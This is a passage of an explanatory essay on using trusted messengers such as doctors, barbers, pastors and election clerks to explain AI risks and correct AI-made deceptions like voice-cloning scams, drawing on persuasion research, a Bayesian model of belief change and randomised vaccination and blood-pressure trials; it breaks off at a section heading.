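# Trusted intermediaries for communicating AI risks and correcting AI-driven deception

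## What trusted intermediaries are and why a messenger can change a belief

A trusted intermediary is a person or local body that passes on information from a more distant source to people who already know or trust them. The source might be a health ministry, a university laboratory or a national election authority. The intermediary might be a family doctor, a pastor, a barber, a librarian, a county election clerk or an online creator with long-time followers. Public health, where most of the practical experience lies, usually calls them "trusted messengers". They could help their communities recognise deception made with artificial intelligence, such as a cloned voice on the telephone, and explain the risks that AI itself poses.

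County Health Rankings' *Trusted messengers for vaccinations*, an entry in an American guide to community health strategies, names doctors, community health workers, barbers and hairdressers, faith leaders, politicians and celebrities as messengers. They usually share a language or a background with their audience, but their relationships to it differ. A barber has what researchers call embeddedness. He lives among the people he talks to, so they can watch what he does and punish a falsehood by going to another barber. Liberia's government relied on embeddedness during the 2014 Ebola epidemic, when it sent residents to talk to their neighbours. Followers can abandon a celebrity too, but they seldom see enough of her life to know when she deserves it.

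### From opinion leaders to trusted messengers

The idea goes back to research on American voters in the presidential campaign of 1940. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues found that voters were influencing one another face to face, whereas many social theorists of the time pictured the public as isolated individuals, easily swayed by anyone with access to a newspaper or a radio station. This finding led to the two-step flow hypothesis, which holds that ideas pass from the media to certain attentive and sociable people, the "opinion leaders", and from them to friends and relatives who follow the news less closely. Looking back on the hypothesis seventy years later in *Where Are Opinion Leaders Leading Us?*, Lazarsfeld's collaborator Elihu Katz (2015) wrote that opinion leaders "popped up everywhere, in all social classes".

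Katz (2022) conceded in *His Master's Voice* that the two-step flow began as a hypothesis based on people's descriptions of themselves as influential or influenced. This was thin evidence, and tracing particular decisions was a firmer method. When a respondent credited someone else with a change of mind, interviewers questioned both people separately. They found that the leaders did pay more attention to the media than the people they had influenced. *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957), a review of the successive studies, judged the hypothesis largely corroborated.

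Later research complicated the two-step theory. The two steps became many as researchers moved from studying pairs of people to whole networks. Some apparent influence turned out to be selection, because people drop friends who disagree with them. Researchers also disagreed over whether leadership carries over from one subject to another. Young women led on fashion, for example, while other people dominated conversations about politics. This matters for AI because a pastor people trust about marriage may have no standing on software. In a rival "one-step" theory, which Katz attributes to Bennett and Manheim, new media fit each person so closely that nobody needs an interpreter.

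Online creators don't fit neatly into either theory, because they are mass media, yet followers feel that they know them. Audiences felt this way about media figures before the internet. During the Second World War, the radio singer Kate Smith was a kind of mother figure to millions of Americans, whom she urged to buy war bonds. In a 2025 commentary for the National Academy of Medicine, Brinleigh Murphy-Reuter and Amelia Burke-Garcia treat creators as today's opinion leaders and put their number in the United States at nearly 30 million. Both have a stake in the AI tools they recommend for creators. Murphy-Reuter runs a non-profit that is developing one, and Burke-Garcia directs a research initiative on them.

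Today's trusted messengers differ greatly from the opinion leaders of 1940 because organisations recruit and train them, whereas researchers found opinion leaders already at work. Minnesota's health department trains "vaccine ambassadors", and Bronx Health REACH, a community programme in New York, works through clergy, teachers and the owners of salons and barbershops. Evidence that ideas spread through opinion leaders does not establish that recruiting messengers will work. County Health Rankings rates the vaccine programmes "Expert Opinion", which means that credible experts recommend them but research on their effects is limited.

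### Knowledge, honesty and shared interests

Source credibility is how far an audience thinks a source knows the truth and will tell it. Aristotle said a persuasive speaker needs practical intelligence, virtue and good will. Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015), in *Measuring Laypeople’s Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, found much the same division with a questionnaire. They showed 237 people an invented blog post in which a scientist described his tests of a drug meant to sharpen the mind, and asked them to rate the author on pairs of opposites such as competent–incompetent and honest–dishonest. The ratings fell into three groups, which they named expertise (whether the source knows the subject), integrity (whether the source will say what they know) and benevolence (whether the source wants what is good for people like the listener).

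Ratings of expertise, integrity and benevolence overlap unevenly. Integrity and benevolence had a correlation of 0.63, where 1 would mean they always moved together, while expertise correlated with integrity at 0.51 and with benevolence at only 0.37. So people can easily see a scientist as an expert without believing that the scientist is on their side, and surveys suggest that many do. In the November 2020 German survey used in *An anchor in troubled times*, 71% of respondents agreed that they trusted scientists because scientists are experts, 64% because scientists work to rules and standards, and 45% because they do research in the public interest. *‘Follow the science’*, a study of trust in experts during the coronavirus pandemic, describes the same ordering in earlier research.

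David Sleeth-Keppler, Robert Perkowitz and Meighen Speiser asked more than 1,700 American adults whom they would trust for guidance about solutions to climate change, a question closer to AI policy than vaccination is. According to the summary in Center for Public Interest Communications' *The Messenger Is The Message* (2015), people who did not rely mainly on scientists or President Obama relied more on neighbours, co-workers, religious leaders and the like, who might therefore reach them as intermediaries. Those who trusted the scientists tended to trust their friends and family as well. The survey asked only whom people would trust and did not test whether a messenger could change their minds.

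However, a well-meaning neighbour still has to get knowledge from someone else. In *Can a Bayes' Net approach capture intuitive use of sequential testimonies*, Madsen, Connor Desai and colleagues modelled a witness's trustworthiness and her access to accurate information as separate quantities. In two studies, the model closely matched people's judgments of guilt in legal cases. For an intermediary, access means a connection to the distant source. An honest librarian who relays a mistaken bulletin spreads the mistake and lends it her credibility.

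The messenger effect is the change in belief or behaviour that results from changing a message's source while keeping its content the same. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale history students articles on four current topics, each with a named source. Some students read an article on atomic submarines attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer; others read the same article attributed to *Pravda*, the Soviet newspaper, which about 1% of the class thought trustworthy. Across the four topics, net opinion moved towards the article's position in 23.0% of cases with a trusted source and 6.6% with a distrusted one, a gap of 16.4 percentage points. The students learned the facts equally well either way, so the difference was in whether they accepted the article's position.

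The main analysis used only 61 students, and the effect varied by topic. The gap was 36 points on submarines, but on the future of cinemas the distrusted gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine. The study also had no neutral source, so Hovland and Weiss could not tell whether the trusted names had increased persuasion or the distrusted ones had reduced it.

### A simple model of belief change

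Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a compact account of why the name should matter. In terms of odds it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(messenger says it if true) / P(messenger says it if false)

The prior odds are what the listener believed beforehand, and the posterior odds are what she should believe afterwards. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a claim is true, so her prior odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. She then hears it from a messenger who she thinks would say it 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3, so her new odds are 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75/1.75, or about 43%.

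Now suppose that the messenger would make the claim 90% of the time whether or not it was true, because somebody is paying her to, as a company might pay a creator. The ratio is 1 and the listener stays at 20%. Even if she is eloquent, well liked and correct, her statement gives the listener no evidence, because she is equally likely to make it if the claim is false. The ratio is also 1 for an honest person who has no idea of the answer, so the listener learns as little from her as from the paid messenger. Testimony against the speaker's own interest can be much stronger evidence. If an AI company's engineer would criticise her employer's product 30% of the time when the criticism was true and 3% when it was false, the ratio is 10 and the listener moves from 20% to about 71%.

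All these probabilities are the listener's own estimates. A swindler with a good reputation will therefore be very persuasive, and an honest messenger will persuade nobody if the audience wrongly believes he is being paid to say what he says. The model explains how people are persuaded, but whether their beliefs become more accurate depends on how accurate their estimates are.

Doubt about a messenger also limits how far she can change a listener's belief, as Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) point out in *Argument Content and Argument Source*. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 60% chance that the messenger reports the truth and a 40% chance that her report is no better than a coin toss. If the claim is true, the chance of hearing it is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If it is false, the chance is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The ratio is 4, so a listener who starts at 20% belief reaches 50% at most, however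 strong the messenger's evidence is. Better evidence and a more trusted messenger therefore each increase the other's effect.

Hahn and colleagues tested this with 97 sixth-form students in Wales, who judged how convinced someone should be of a claim, such as that a drug was safe. The speaker had read about either one experiment or fifty, in either the journal *Science* or a circular email. Stronger evidence and a better source each raised the ratings, and together they raised them by more than the sum of their separate effects. The students were judging what ought to convince someone else, which is a weaker test than whether they would change their own minds.

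The listener judges the messenger and the claim at the same time. In the coin-toss example, the claim seemed unlikely at first, and a truthful messenger would seldom have had reason to make it. By the same arithmetic, the listener's trust in the messenger falls from 60% to about 38%, even as the listener's belief in the claim rises. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) found a similar pattern in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*. When a source made an unexpected claim, participants lowered their rating of its reliability by about 1.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10; when the claim was expected, they raised it by about half a point. A repeat with a different sample confirmed the rise but was inconclusive on the fall. Still, a messenger who brings surprising news probably loses some credibility, which matters to anyone who asks a pastor to talk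 to his congregation about AI risks.

Collins and colleagues also found that hearing a claim from a distrusted source could make people believe it less. Belief fell by 0.7 points when the speaker was unreliable, and by 1.7 when the study was repeated. In the model, this is a ratio below 1, which means the listener thinks the speaker is more likely to make the claim if it is false than if it is true. When two political camps see each other this way, evidence from one side moves the other further away, and simulated societies built on this assumption typically polarise.

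A wary listener can still be rational. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) proves that someone who doubts how a piece of information came about, but is otherwise consistent, should still use Bayes' rule. Her conclusion is a weighted average of two answers, one that accepts the information as presented and one based on her own suspicions about it. She needs some basis for setting the weights. Hu and Ho, in *Common sense reasoning about credibility*, argue that a listener can judge a source's expertise and intentions on a new topic only by anchoring on knowledge the two already share. A neighbour who was right about the flooded road and the school closure has provided that anchor, but a listener and a source may share very little knowledge about AI.

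### Where people depart from the model

Some of what looks like tribalism fits the model, because a listener who expects the other party to lie is using a low ratio. Identity also has an effect outside the model when people reject a claim because accepting it would embarrass them among their friends, which has no bearing on whether the claim is true. An observer would find it hard to tell the two apart. In the experiment by Hovland and Weiss, students read identical articles attributed to either a trusted or a distrusted source. When students already agreed with an article's conclusion and the source was trusted, 71.7% thought the conclusion justified, compared with 36.7% when they had not agreed beforehand and the source was distrusted.

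Emotion is a clearer example of persuasion that doesn't depend on evidence. Hahn and colleagues cite experiments in which mood, physical arousal and distraction all changed how persuasive a message was. A scammer who imitates a sobbing grandson on the phone knows that the grandmother will be too upset to judge whether the call is real.

In the model, a second messenger with a ratio of 3 raises the listener's belief from 43% to about 69% if he found out for himself. If he merely repeats what the first messenger said, her belief should stay at 43%. People are bad at discounting repetition, and a statement they have seen or heard before tends to feel truer than a new one. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and it helps rumours as readily as corrections. Ten messengers reading from one script may therefore persuade more people than their evidence warrants.

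The messenger's influence also fades with time. When Hovland and Weiss questioned their students again after four weeks, agreement with the trusted sources had dropped and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen, which closed the gap and left net changes of about 12% and 14%, respectively. Hovland and Weiss thought the students still remembered the content but no longer spontaneously connected it with its source.

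### Correcting a fake and explaining a risk

The two jobs make very different demands on a messenger. A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. It usually makes a claim about a particular event, and somebody can usually check it. The grandson can answer his phone, and the bank can confirm whether it called. If voters receive a recording saying that their polling place has moved, the election clerk can look it up. A messenger correcting a deepfake needs access to the facts and a quick answer, since the money may leave the account within the hour and the polls close that evening, but she needs no expertise in AI. The clerk's likelihood ratio can also be very high, because the whole town will know by the next day if she was wrong, and each correct answer adds to her record. Some fakes are harder to check. With a recording of a private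 conversation, the only evidence may be the word of the people who were in the room.

Explaining AI risk is slower, and the messenger has less evidence to point to. A telephone call can't settle whether future systems might escape human control, or how many people in a given town will lose their jobs to them. Specialists who have read the same papers give widely different answers. Events may not show who was right for years, if ever, so neighbours cannot easily catch a messenger in an error, and embeddedness gives them much less reason to trust her. The subject is also tied to policy. A messenger who calls the danger grave will sound to many listeners as if she is arguing for regulation, and one who plays it down as if she is siding with the industry. If listeners conclude that she would have said the same thing whether or not it was true, her ratio moves towards 1, as the paid messenger's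 does.

A messenger can do better by choosing claims she can vouch for. She can describe how far researchers disagree, or what a particular system did in a particular test, and a librarian can check these claims and a sceptic can look them up. Some warnings both communicate AI risk and help counter deception. For example, a swindler can copy a voice from a short recording, and anyone who doubts this can see it done. Larger predictions can't be demonstrated this way, and there is no agreed figure that a messenger should persuade her audience to accept. Correcting a fake succeeds if people stop believing it, but someone may fully understand what she says about AI risk and still be less worried than she is.

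## Deciding whether a messenger will help: what health trials found

Before recruiting anyone, a planner needs to know whether a messenger would achieve more than a leaflet, an advert or doing nothing. Randomised trials are the best guide because people are assigned at random to hear from the messenger or not, so the groups should otherwise be alike. Most of the good trials come from health, and their results differ widely. In the Czech Republic, three charts about doctors' opinions raised vaccination, and the effect lasted more than eight months. In the United States and France, videos by doctors and nurses reached 29 million people and had no detectable effect.

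To isolate the messenger's effect, a trial must give everyone the same content under different names, and few trials do. *Nudging to increase the uptake of cancer screening*, a review, describes one that came close. Huf and colleagues sent different text-message reminders to book a cervical screening, and the version that included the name of the primary care practitioner did best, raising uptake by 5 percentage points. Most trials compare people who heard from a messenger with people who received no message, so they can't show whether the messenger or the information made the difference. That comparison may be enough for a planner who is choosing between sending somebody and sending nobody. Trials that compare different kinds of messenger help with the later decision about whom to recruit.

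### The Czech doctors' survey

*Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of Czech doctors. At the start of 2021, the researchers suspected that many Czechs were hesitating over the new vaccines because they wrongly thought doctors were divided about them. The Czech Medical Chamber, which every doctor in the country must join, sent the survey to the 70% of its members who communicate with it by email, and 9,650 replied. Of these, 89% trusted the approved vaccines, 9% didn't know and 2% did not trust them. About 90% had been vaccinated or intended to be, and 95% would recommend the vaccine to their patients.

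Only 24% of the doctors contacted replied, and those who favoured the vaccine may have been more likely to reply. However, those who replied resembled the whole profession in age, sex, seniority and location. Later records showed that 88% of Czech doctors were vaccinated, although the law did not require it.

In a broadly representative panel of 2,101 adults, almost nine in ten underestimated how many doctors trusted the vaccines. The most common guess was 50%, and the average was 61%. Most people thought doctors were divided, with 76% putting the share who trusted the vaccines between 20% and 80%, so the panel was not split between people who thought doctors were for the vaccines and people who thought they were against. Bartoš and colleagues suspect that journalists caused some of this by giving a sceptical doctor as much airtime as a supportive one, but they could not test this.

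On 15 March 2021 the researchers showed 1,050 randomly chosen panel members the results of the doctors' survey. This group saw three charts once, each with a short written summary. The other 1,051 members heard nothing about the survey. The researchers then questioned both groups eleven more times, up to the end of November.

Two weeks after seeing the charts, the first group's average estimate of doctors' trust was 5 points higher than the other group's, and the share who intended to have the vaccine was about 3 points higher. Few could act on this yet, because the government was still rationing doses by age and occupation. As more people became eligible, a gap in vaccination rates opened, reached 4 to 5 points in July and stayed there. For July to November as a whole, the estimated gap is 3.5 points with the statistical controls that the researchers had registered in advance, and 4.4 points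 with controls that an automatic procedure selected. The second figure adjusts for some chance differences between the groups, since the people who saw the charts were slightly less vaccinated at the start and gave lower estimates of doctors' trust. Either estimate implies roughly one extra vaccination for every 25 people who saw the charts.

Respondents reported their own vaccinations, so some might have lied to please the researchers. To check, Bartoš and colleagues had a different survey company ask the same people whether they had been vaccinated. Only two respondents who had claimed a vaccination now denied it, one from each group. The researchers also asked for details from the official EU certificate, and people who had seen the charts were no less willing or able to provide those details.

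Perhaps the most surprising result is that the effect lasted. Between March and November, the comparison group lived through government campaigns, tighter restrictions on the unvaccinated and a wave of infection that gave the country one of the highest death rates in the world, but its vaccination rate still did not catch up. So the charts did more than speed up vaccination among people who would have had the vaccine anyway.

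How the charts worked is less clear. The average guess was 28 points below the truth, and the charts closed only 5 points of that gap, yet vaccination rose by almost as much as the estimates did. A minority may have changed their minds completely, or the charts may also have worked in another way, for instance by leading people to think their own doctor would probably recommend the vaccine. The effect was concentrated among people who had guessed too low and people who had not planned to get vaccinated, which fits the theory that the charts corrected a false belief. Bartoš and colleagues call these subgroup results tentative because the differences between groups were not always statistically significant.

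### Similar messages in Poland, Britain and Italy

Polish researchers tested much the same idea later in the pandemic and got a different result. Czarnek and Kossowska (2024), in *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, began with a survey of 699 adults. Those who thought that more medical scientists considered the vaccines safe were much more likely to believe in the vaccines, with a correlation of 0.69. This correlation alone does not show that publicising the consensus would persuade people.

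In December 2021 Czarnek and Kossowska tested this on 612 people. Some read that 97% of medical scientists believe COVID-19 vaccines are safe, and others read that 97% think brushing your teeth is good for your gums. The vaccine message raised estimates of the scientific consensus by about 9 points straight away and about 6 points a week later, at least as much as the Czech charts did. Attitudes to the vaccines hardly changed. Ten of the twelve effects the researchers examined were not significant, and the other two followed no consistent pattern. A second experiment with 1,051 people in June 2022 also found no significant effect on attitudes or intentions to have a first dose or booster.

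People who distrusted scientists raised their estimates of the consensus the most, since they had started lowest, but there was no sign that this made their attitudes more favourable. People can learn that scientists agree without changing their own views. Most Poles who wanted a vaccine had also had months to get one. The unvaccinated participants rated their intention to have a first dose at about 1.6 on average, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5.

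However, the two countries' experiments differed in their messages as well as their dates. The Polish message was a single sentence about unnamed "medical scientists", whereas the Czech charts came from a large survey by the national doctors' association. Czarnek and Kossowska measured attitudes and intentions but did not track who got vaccinated.

*Medical Expert Endorsement Fails to Reduce Vaccine Hesitancy in U.K. Residents* (Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues, 2023) reports a British trial that ran from April to June 2021. It followed 2,247 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. The researchers first asked hesitant participants what worried them. Then, in six rounds ten days apart, they sent half the sample replies to these worries, each introduced as something that most experts agreed on. The other half received no replies. The researchers had consulted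 ten experts but did not tell participants the number.

Among the 812 people whom the health service offered a dose during the trial, 61.7% of those who received the replies took it, compared with 59.6% of the rest. That difference could easily be chance, but the result is only weak evidence against messengers. With so few people, the margin of error is nearly 7 points either way, so the trial could have missed an effect as large as the Czech one. There was also hardly anyone left to persuade. Half of eligible Britons had already had a dose before the trial began, and only 32 of the participants who completed it had said at the outset that they would refuse one.

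The shortage of refusers does not fully explain the lack of change, because many more participants doubted how well vaccines protect people, and their beliefs did not change either. The replies may have addressed worries that many participants did not have. The first reply concerned how quickly companies had developed the vaccines, but 71% of the British participants who were asked already thought the time frame appropriate.

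In Italy, where only 58% thought so, the same team ran a parallel experiment that comes closer to measuring a messenger effect. Everyone received the replies, but some people read that most experts agreed with the replies and others read that most survey respondents did. Citing expert agreement raised intentions and beliefs but did not significantly raise vaccination.

### Doctors on Facebook

The largest trials tested mass messaging by doctors. In *The impact of large-scale social media advertising campaigns on COVID-19 vaccination*, Ho, Breza and colleagues had doctors and nurses, usually in uniform, record videos of about 30 seconds that answered common questions, such as whether the vaccines alter a person's DNA. Facebook then ran the videos as adverts for free in randomly chosen areas where vaccination was low. The American trial covered 1,397 counties, including some that received no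 adverts, and its campaign reached 17.8 million users from December 2021 to January 2022. The French campaign reached 11.5 million in February and March 2022.

Some areas received the videos directly. In others, a "Friends" version encouraged viewers to share information about vaccines with people they knew. A third version, "Gossips", ran only in the United States and asked viewers to get their most influential friends to encourage others. It drew on earlier work in Indian villages, where some of the same researchers asked residents who was best at spreading news. More children got their vaccines when the researchers reminded those people to encourage vaccination.

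None of the three versions had a detectable effect on vaccinations in either country, and these null results were precise, unlike the British one. In the American counties without adverts, the vaccination rate rose by 2.34 points during the campaign. The data are compatible with the direct videos having added at most 0.13 points to that rise, the Friends version 0.16 and the Gossips version 0.08. In France the upper limit was about 0.02. These figures cover everyone in an area, including people who never saw an advert, so the effect on viewers could have been somewhat larger. It is still unlikely to have come close to the Czech result.

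Nearly half of the American users watched the videos for at least three seconds, which is good for an online advert, though only 3–5% watched at least half of a video. Only 0.6% of American users clicked through to the study's website, and only five people in the United States and two in France signed up as "vaccine ambassadors". The Friends and Gossips versions therefore show that an advert is a very poor way to recruit messengers. They are weak evidence on whether friends can persuade each other, because so few friends seem to have tried.

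The format had worked a year earlier. Breza, Stanford and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel*, used similar videos to ask Americans to stay at home for Thanksgiving and Christmas in 2020. In the days before each holiday, the distance people travelled fell by about 1 percentage point more in counties with heavy advertising than in counties with light advertising. The share who left home on the holiday itself did not change. Skipping one trip is also a smaller request than getting a vaccination after refusing it for months.

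Ho and colleagues think that by the winter of 2021–22 most people had made up their minds. The French government had made life so difficult for unvaccinated people the previous summer that most of those still unvaccinated were determined to stay that way. The new Omicron variant may also have weakened the case for the vaccine, since it seemed milder and infected vaccinated people more easily. Social media adverts did somewhat better early in the vaccine roll-out. In *Digital Public Health Interventions at Scale*, Athey, Grabarz and colleagues (2022) analysed 819 randomised experiments with such adverts from the first year. On average the adverts shifted what people said they believed by close to 1%, at a cost of about $3.41 for each person influenced. They were especially good at telling people how to get a vaccine.

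### Village heads and clergy in Cross River State

In southern Nigeria, the messengers were people parents already knew. *Effects of engaging communities in decision-making and action* (Oyo-Ita, Bosch-Capblanch and colleagues, 2021) reports a cluster-randomised trial in eight local government areas of Cross River State. Four areas received the programme, which trained 23 village heads, clan heads and religious leaders in each area in vaccination and community leadership, over eight sessions in 18 months. The leaders then talked about vaccines at village meetings, in churches and in a mosque. Health workers learned to display local vaccination figures on a portable board so that the leaders could see how many children started their vaccines and then dropped out. The programme also revived nine local health committees that had stopped meeting.

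The main outcome was the share of children under two who were up to date with all the vaccines due at their age. It rose from 46% to 52% in areas with the programme and from 48% to 55% in areas without it, so the programme made no difference to this outcome. But the share of children who had never had any vaccine fell from 7% to 0.4% with the programme (five of 1,276 children at the final survey) and stayed at 10% without it (128 of 1,274). More children also had their vaccines on time. For measles, the share rose from 19% to 41% with the programme and stayed at 24% without it.

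Oyo-Ita and colleagues suggest that the clinics' schedules limited vaccination. Most clinics offered vaccinations only once a month, so a mother who missed the day waited another four weeks, and village heads could not change that. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by opening some clinics more often.

There are other reasons for caution. The trial had only four areas on each side, and at the start 42% of families in the programme areas lived in hard-to-reach places, compared with 10% elsewhere. Interviewers also saw more vaccination cards in the programme areas as the trial went on, which may have biased the comparison. And since the programme also trained health workers and revived the committees, nobody can say how much the leaders achieved by themselves.

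### Barbers and pharmacists in Los Angeles

High blood pressure kills Black men in the United States at a higher rate than any other group. They see doctors less often than Black women do, but many see a barber regularly. *A Cluster-Randomized Trial of Blood-Pressure Reduction in Black Barbershops* (Victor, Lynch and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 319 customers of 52 Black-owned shops in Los Angeles, all with a systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading) of at least 140 mm Hg. In some shops, barbers encouraged the men to change their habits and see a doctor. In the others, barbers encouraged them to meet a pharmacist who came to the shop, prescribed drugs under an agreement with the man's doctor, and came back to check on him.

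After six months, systolic pressure had fallen by 27.0 mm Hg in the shops with pharmacists and by 9.3 mm Hg in the shops without. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the fall was 21.6 mm Hg greater in the shops with pharmacists, a very large effect for a community programme. The share of men taking blood-pressure drugs rose from 55% to 100% in the shops with pharmacists and from 53% to 63% in the others. *A qualitative analysis of post-hoc interviews with multilevel participants*, a later study of the programme, reports that the results held at 12 months.

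Both groups in this trial had barbers, so it shows what happened when pharmacists joined them, although people often cite it as proof of what a trusted barber can do. The barbers were meant to measure blood pressure, but they did so in only 6 of the 28 shops, and the pharmacists took over the job. In the comparison shops, where the barbers' main task was to talk about health and send men to the doctor, the men did not report seeing a doctor any more often than before.

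An earlier trial gives a better idea of what barbers achieve without a pharmacist. It took place in 17 Dallas barbershops, according to *Usual prevention in unusual settings*, a review of health programmes in businesses. Barbers who measured blood pressure and urged men to see a doctor lowered systolic pressure by only 2.5 mm Hg more than barbers who handed out pamphlets. Victor and colleagues blame this partly on the trial's design and partly on the doctors, who rarely increased the men's medication when they came in. *Multilevel Interventions Demonstrate Mixed Effectiveness for Improving Blood Pressure Outcomes* describes a similar pattern in a subgroup of men in a barber programme. Men referred by their barbers to a hypertension specialist improved, but those referred to a primary care doctor did not.

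Still, the barbers may have made the pharmacists more effective. In earlier trials with men whose blood pressure was about as high, pharmacists in ordinary health care settings lowered it by 7 mm Hg on average, a third of the Los Angeles figure. The barber's endorsement could explain some of the difference, and so could the convenience of seeing a pharmacist somewhere the men already went. No shop had a pharmacist without an encouraging barber, so the trial can't separate the two effects. The programme also needs a lot of skilled labour, since each man met a pharmacist about seven times in six months. *Finding Optimal Locations for Implementing Innovative Hypertension Management Approaches* notes that nobody has yet put the model into everyday use on a large scale.

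### What stood in people's way

The results make more sense in light of what was stopping people in each place. Many Czechs held a false belief that one number could correct, and they heard the number before most of them had to decide. Many of the remaining unvaccinated people in Poland, France and the United States had already made up their minds. In Cross River State, leaders could bring families to the clinic for a first vaccine but could not make the clinic open more often. The men in Los Angeles needed a prescription, and a pharmacist wrote it in the shop. Messengers seem to help when people lack a fact or don't trust whoever is offering it. They seem to help little when the obstacle is access, a settled opinion or a decision already made.

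This explanation is weak because it came after the results, and with enough possible obstacles to choose from, one can explain any trial. It also fits some of the evidence badly. If it were right, the experts' replies should have helped the British participants who doubted the vaccines' protection, but they did not. The effects of timing and settled opinion are also hard to separate, because easily persuaded people get vaccinated first and a late campaign reaches mostly refusers. The Czech comparison group complicates even that account. Some of its members would apparently have been vaccinated if they had seen the charts in March, but no later campaign persuaded them. It is not known whether the same charts would still have worked on them in November.

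The trials provide the least evidence about distrust, because none of them measured it at the start and then showed that a messenger had overcome it. The Nigerian result suggests that a messenger might, since parents who had kept their children away from every vaccine presumably had some reason. But the reason may have been that nobody had told them when the clinic opened, not that they distrusted vaccines.

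Intentions are a poor guide to whether a messenger will change behaviour. The Czech charts raised both intentions, by about 3 points, and vaccinations, by about 4, but the Italian experiment raised intentions without significantly increasing vaccination. For trusted-messenger programmes in general, County Health Rankings lists greater confidence in vaccines as the expected benefit and more vaccinations only as a possible one. The same could easily happen with AI. Someone may leave a library talk determined never to be fooled by a cloned voice, and still wire money when she gets a call that sounds like her daughter crying.

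### Questions to ask before recruiting messengers

A planner should start by finding out what people believe and whether it's wrong. Bartoš and colleagues asked the panel to guess the doctors' views before showing anyone the charts, so they knew there was a false belief to correct. Vriens, Tummolini and Andrighetto (2023), in *Vaccine-hesitant people misperceive the social norm of vaccination*, recommend starting in a similar way for messages about what other people do, and warn that a campaign may backfire if nobody has checked what the norm is. For voice cloning, a planner could ask people in a short survey whether a caller who sounds exactly like their son must be their son. If nearly everyone already says no, a messenger who explains cloning has little to correct. Experts on the larger risks of AI have no consensus like the Czech doctors', so there may be no single number to report.

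The next question is whether the correct belief would change what people do. In Poland it apparently didn't. A planner can check how people who already know the fact behave. If customers who have heard of voice cloning lose money to it as often as those who haven't, they probably need information less than a habit, such as hanging up and calling back on a number they already have.

Then somebody should work out what a persuaded person has to do next, as Victor and colleagues did when they put the pharmacist in the barbershop. Suppose a pastor persuades his congregation to check suspicious calls with their bank. If the bank's fraud line is closed on Sunday afternoon, or takes 40 minutes to answer, they may not get through. The planner might do better to spend the money on improving the fraud line, or to have a bank employee sit with the pastor after the service and help people set up a block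 on large transfers.

It also matters how many people are still undecided and when they will decide. The British trial began with almost no refusers, while the Facebook trials began with almost only refusers. *Testing Theory-Enhanced Messaging to Promote COVID-19 Vaccination* reports another late trial, which tested three kinds of message in the spring of 2024 on Americans who had skipped the latest COVID-19 vaccine. Between 0.9% and 1.6% of each group got it within four weeks, with no meaningful difference between the messages. An election clerk who wants voters to ignore fake notices about polling places should reach them before the notices do. The timing may be better for messages about AI risk, at least where people have not yet tied their opinion to a party.

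The planner also has to check the information, because a messenger can pass on doubts as well as facts. The American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used to state on its website that vaccines do not cause autism, but later replaced this with text that emphasises uncertainty. LISAvienna, a life-science organisation, reports on an experiment in which people who read the new text became more worried about vaccine safety and less willing to be vaccinated. A nurse who accurately relayed that text to her patients would probably have the same effect on them.

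A planner should find out whether the recruits will do the work. Most of the Los Angeles barbers did not measure blood pressure, although they had agreed to take part and been trained. She can try the task with three or four people for a month before building a programme on it. Finally, she should ask whether something cheaper would work. If people lack only the number of the bank's fraud line, an advert or a sticker on the telephone may work as well as a pastor.

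## Choosing and training messengers

Planners have to choose among messengers with different strengths. A doctor knows more about vaccines than a neighbour, but the neighbour may seem more honest, and the village gossip may reach more people than either. Two trials that varied the messenger, in the United States and Indonesia, had different results.

### Doctors and laypeople in the United States

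Alsan and Eichmeyer (2024), in *Experimental Evidence on the Effectiveness of Nonexperts for Improving Vaccine Demand*, recruited 2,893 Black and White American men online over two winters. None had a college education, and none had yet received that season's flu vaccine. Each man watched a video of less than a minute in which a speaker explained that the vaccine halves the chance of catching flu and seldom has side effects. The speakers were actors who read the same script in two roles. They wore a white coat, a tie and a stethoscope to play doctors, and a white short-sleeved shirt to play laypeople.

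Only Black men took part in the comparison between doctors and laypeople, and all the speakers were Black. The 845 viewers rated the laypeople well below the doctors as sources of medical advice, by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings varied), but remembered slightly more of what the laypeople said. Men who heard a layperson scored 2 points higher on intention to get a flu vaccine, which could easily be chance. They scored 8.8 points higher on intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine, compared with an average of 43 out of 100 among men who saw a doctor.

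These two results are odd together because the video was about flu and did not mention COVID-19. In a follow-up survey some weeks later, men who had seen a layperson were also 15 points more likely to report that they or someone in their household had since had a flu vaccine. But many participants had dropped out by then, and Alsan and Eichmeyer advise caution about that figure.

Laypeople did best with the men who were hardest to persuade, those who had never had a flu vaccine. Among these men, hearing a layperson instead of a doctor raised intentions to have the flu and COVID-19 vaccines by nearly half. Black men rated a White doctor's message more highly when the doctor admitted that the medical community may have broken people's trust in the past. Having a Black doctor deliver the message without this admission improved ratings by about as much. However, both changes raised intentions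 mainly among men who had had a flu vaccine in the previous two years. The doctor's race made no difference to White men. They saw only doctors, so the study didn't test whether they would have preferred a layperson.

Alsan and Eichmeyer suggest that some viewers see doctors as working for insurers or drug companies as well as for patients. In the model of belief change, such a doctor has excellent access to the facts but would recommend the vaccine whether or not they supported it, so the likelihood ratio of his recommendation is close to 1. The layperson seems to have nothing to gain. But his script began with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's recommendation, so he was passing on expert advice, as an intermediary does. The experiment therefore gives little support for replacing experts with amateurs, but it suggests that an expert need not deliver the advice in person.

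### Volunteers, notables and neighbours in West Java

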